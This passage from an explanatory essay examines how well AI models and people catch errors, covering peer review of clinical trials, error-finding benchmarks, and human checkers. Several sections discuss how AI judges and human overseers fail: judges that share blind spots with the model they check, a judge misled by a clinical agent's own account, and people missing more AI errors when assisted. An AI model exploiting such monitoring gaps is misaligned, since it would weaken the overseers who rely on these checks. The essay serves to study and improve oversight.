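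Because the papers were old, the models might have seen them in training. Rust's team therefore ran a second test, without internet access, on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. According to the Russian science site N + 1, these papers contained the same 14 types of error. The best model found 99% of the errors, so memory can't explain the result. Reviews took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes on average, depending on the model.

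The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a language model keeps checking after it finds a serious error. The models can also apply today's standards for clinical trials, some of which weren't yet in general use in 2008.

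Stopping early probably explains only part of the gap, though. Reviewers who did not reject a paper had found no fatal flaw that would give them a reason to stop, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they noticed fewer errors than those who did reject it. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased assignment of patients, the error that reviewers as a whole found most often. Short training courses barely helped reviewers find more errors.

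Low motivation does not seem to be the whole explanation either. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who run a service that pays academics well to review draft papers. They compared 134 of these reviews with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, rated the AI review higher in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

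Ten pairs is a small sample, and the editors chose the better review rather than counting the errors each reviewer caught. But King had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and he now thinks his organisation will have to change what it does.

AI models also did the grading in Rust's experiment. N + 1 reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 compared each review with a fixed answer key, without knowing who had written the review. AI judges tend to favour their own text, and Queen and Zou found that this bias is getting stronger. The winning model came from the same company as both judges. However, an answer key leaves less room for favouritism than a general question about quality. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also found 94% of the errors, so favouritism is unlikely to explain much of the difference between 96% and 27%.

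The false alarms are a bigger concern. In control material without planted errors, the models still flagged faults in 14% to 29% of cases. A checker that flagged everything would catch every error, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Some of those alarms may have been correct. The models reported problems in unaltered papers from leading journals, including *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The most common problem they reported was that the results didn't support the conclusions, a fault that published papers often have. An answer key covers only the errors that researchers planted, so someone with the right expertise has to decide whether each of the other reported problems is real.

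### From planted errors to real ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than about 21% of the errors.

Those models were older than the ones Rust's team tested, so the gap between 21% and 96% partly reflects progress. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) also tested older models, in the same field as Rust's experiment. CONSORT is a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials. The study concluded that models recognised well-reported items but could not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. Less than a year later, Rust's team found almost the opposite about methodological flaws.

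These three studies don't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from easier errors. Running the 2026 models on SPOT would help settle this. Clinical trials also follow strict rules, and departures from those rules are easier to detect than errors in, say, a historical argument.

*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of subjects, including medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts marked the errors in long written solutions. Models then had to judge whether a solution was flawed and, if so, identify the specific error. The table gives the share of errors that the best model and the human experts identified.

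| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| US law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| The same, with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The best models matched or beat the experts on most of this material, though they dated only from 2024 and early 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. People could do better than the expert figures. On the medical questions, for example, one clinician worked alone, and a panel would probably have done better.

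The last row matters most for premise three. It covers arguments that reach the right conclusion about whether a program works but give a wrong explanation. The best model identified only 40% of these errors. A wrong conclusion would show the checker that the reasoning had failed somewhere, but these conclusions are correct. The experts disagreed about many of these arguments, so some of the low scores may reflect cases without a clear answer rather than missed errors.

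Faulty reasoning that leads to a correct conclusion still matters if someone uses the explanation to decide what to repair or applies the same reasoning to the next program.

Recchia and colleagues also found that models missed errors because they lacked the right answer. On graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69.1% of flawed solutions. When the researchers also gave o3 the correct solution, its choice of first error matched the experts' 78.5% of the time. Checkers are therefore likely to do worse on new problems, where nobody has a correct solution to give them.

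Newer models also miss subtle errors in language. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), who work for the language-services company RWS, tested more than 50 models in 30 languages for *M-GATE*. Professional linguists wrote grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to test features that English doesn't have. In Finnish, for instance, the vowels in a suffix have to match those in the rest of the word. A model can write a paragraph that reads like a native speaker's and still accept a sentence with a vowel error that a Finnish child would notice.

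The benchmark scores each model with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors the model flags and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts and FP the number it wrongly flags. Perfect judgement scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The best model scored 0.36. As an illustration, a model that flags 50 of 100 ungrammatical sentences and 16 of 100 grammatical ones would get that score:

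(50 × 84 − 16 × 50) / √(66 × 100 × 100 × 134) ≈ 0.36.

Most models did little better than guessing when asked to find errors, and they accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. Letting a model reason for longer improved its translation more than its error detection, and made some models worse at detecting errors.

Burkert and colleagues picked sentences because leading models found them hard, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary proofreading. The models in Rust's experiment raised false alarms, and a user could respond by ignoring the weaker ones. The scores are more useful as a warning against doing this with a grammar checker that already flags too little, since the user would miss even more errors.

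### When checkers miss the same errors

How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses a tenth of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 10%.

Most real cases lie in between. If m is the share of errors that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

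share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If each checker misses 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the two together miss 5.5% of errors. Two independent checkers would miss 1%, and one checker alone misses 10%.

Adding checkers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Six independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would all miss the same one only once in a million cases. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested six AI judges on single errors planted in the work of a clinical AI agent, which used a simulated patient-records system. Combining the judges raised the score for telling wrong actions from correct ones only from 0.81 to 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. A judge with specialized medical training did worse than its general-purpose counterpart.

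The study recommends that judges see what the records system returned, instead of relying on the agent's final answer or its reasoning. This makes sense because a judge that reads only the agent's account can be misled by whatever misled the agent. The records give the judge evidence that doesn't depend on the agent, which adds much more than having another judge read the same account.

A checker can also share mistakes with the model it checks. If both have learned the same false fact, the model will write it and the checker will accept it. This is a reason for caution about the 96% in Rust's experiment, because people chose the errors in those papers. Suppose a checker catches 96% of the ordinary slips in another model's work but only 10% of the misconceptions the two share. If three in ten errors are shared misconceptions, its overall catch rate is 0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 70%.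 To measure the real rate, researchers would have to use errors that models made, and find them without using a similar model.

### People who check with an assistant

Combining a person with an AI checker might work better than combining several AI checkers, since people and machines should make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks from eight datasets, and compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

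In *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, Illingworth (2026) reports more of the figures and says the researchers are from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants checked AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, and the researchers already knew the right verdict on each answer. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another.

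On these figures, the assistants made hardly any difference on average, because their benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. Assistance improved people's judgements when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people with assistance gave the right verdict only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working alone.

The table shows how this could happen in a thousand cases. It assumes that the AI is wrong in a quarter of them and that the 20.6% applies to the assistant with the 61.7% average. The other numbers follow from the reported results.

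| | Cases | Right verdicts, alone | Right verdicts, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 750 | 533 | 565 |
| AI wrong | 250 | 92 | 52 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With the assistant, people reach 32 more correct verdicts in the first row and 40 fewer in the second. The overall score drops by less than one percentage point, but the number of AI errors people catch falls by more than two-fifths.

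The problem would be even harder to see with a more accurate AI. If the rates in the table stayed the same but the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, people with the assistant would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people alone. The staff would still catch little more than half as many of the AI's errors as they would without the assistant, but an employer comparing these averages would conclude that the assistant had made them better checkers.

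Automation bias is the obvious explanation, but people working alone also did poorly, getting only 36.7% of the cases the AI got wrong right. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they should have been right in about 62.5% of those cases, the same as in all the others. The cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, so even an independent human check adds less than its average accuracy suggests.

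Assistance caused a limited increase in undetected errors. People missed 63.3% of the AI's errors when working alone and 79.4% with assistance, so about 25% more errors got past them. An AI that made 20% fewer errors would offset this increase, and many model upgrades probably achieve that on a fixed task.

Shi and colleagues still see a considerable opportunity in combining human and AI judgements, because the two make some different mistakes. On average, none of the methods they tried improved much on the better of the two alone, and they describe the problem as open. A simple precaution would be to have people record their own verdict before they see the AI's, although the figures above don't show how well that would work.

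The finding bears on a proposal by King and Worthington, reported in Times Higher Education, that some scientific journals could stop routinely using human reviewers. An editor would instead look at the paper, an AI review of it and the author's reply. This might well catch more errors than human reviewers do now, given the results for clinical trials. But the editor would see the AI's opinion from the start, and participants in the October study were worse at correcting the AI when they had its help.

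### Where the time goes

A model that reviews a paper in a few minutes only partly relieves the shortage of checking time. It searches for errors, but a person still has to decide which of the errors it reports are real.

Suppose a journal has 1,000 papers, 5% of which contain a serious error. Its AI checker finds 96% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones, a rate within the range Rust's team found in its controls. An expert needs an hour to check each flagged paper.

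| Papers with a serious error | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Expert hours | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 190 | 238 | 5 |
| 1% | about 10 | 198 | 208 | 22 |

Following up only the flags is far less work than having experts read all 1,000 papers closely. But when the number of flawed papers falls by 80%, the work falls by only 13%, because most of the flags were false alarms. Each error found then takes more than four times as much expert time. A journal with limited money might stop following up the flags, and it would then catch a much smaller share of the errors even though the checker was as good as before.

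So checkers need to raise fewer false alarms as well as catch more errors, especially when errors are rare. If the checker in the second row wrongly flagged 2% of sound papers instead of 20%, the expert would need about 30 hours instead of 208.

The expert time needed also grows with the amount of work. If the journal received three times as many papers, it would need three times as many expert hours, however fast the AI checker was. Someone also has to measure how well each checker performs, and those measurements can soon be out of date because a new leading model arrives about every two months.

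There are signs that checking in science was not keeping up even where AI checkers were available. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an AI tool to look for objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the average for NeurIPS conference papers rose from 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

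Generative AI can't have caused all of this increase, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and papers may also have become longer or more technical. Whatever the cause, authors and reviewers were missing more errors per paper. Authors could have used the same tool to find many of them before publication.

Authors have begun to use such tools. Qazinform cites a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML, another large AI conference, in 2026. Of these, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments before submitting. Authors can often dismiss a false alarm in a minute because they know the work, while an outside reviewer would first have to understand the paper.

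### What a program can check on its own

People's time limits checking much less when a program can determine whether an answer is right. Formal proof is the clearest case. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof looks or whether a person could follow it.

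N + 1 reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with some of the proofs written in Lean. One of these concerns the well-known question of how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The model proved that five aren't enough, so the answer must be six or seven.

The Lean proof checker catches close to 100% of faulty steps, and that rate doesn't fall as the model gets better or the mathematics gets harder. Even a model that fails 99 times out of 100 is useful if a program can throw away the failures. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. Mathematicians have to check the manuscripts without a Lean proof by reading them.

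Most work can be checked automatically only in part. A program can run code, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Experiments are even harder to check automatically. Researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers accepted for talks at ICML and rerun the experiments where they could, according to Qazinform. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight. When an attempt fails, a person has to find out whether the claim is false, the paper leaves out a necessary detail or the agent made a mistake.

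Even in medicine, simple programs can do some of the checking. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* found that fixed rules helped identify missing clinical steps and differences between an agent's report and the records of what it did. A program with a list of required steps doesn't overlook omissions the way readers do, but a clinician still has to take the time to judge whether an unusual patient needed a step that isn't on the list.
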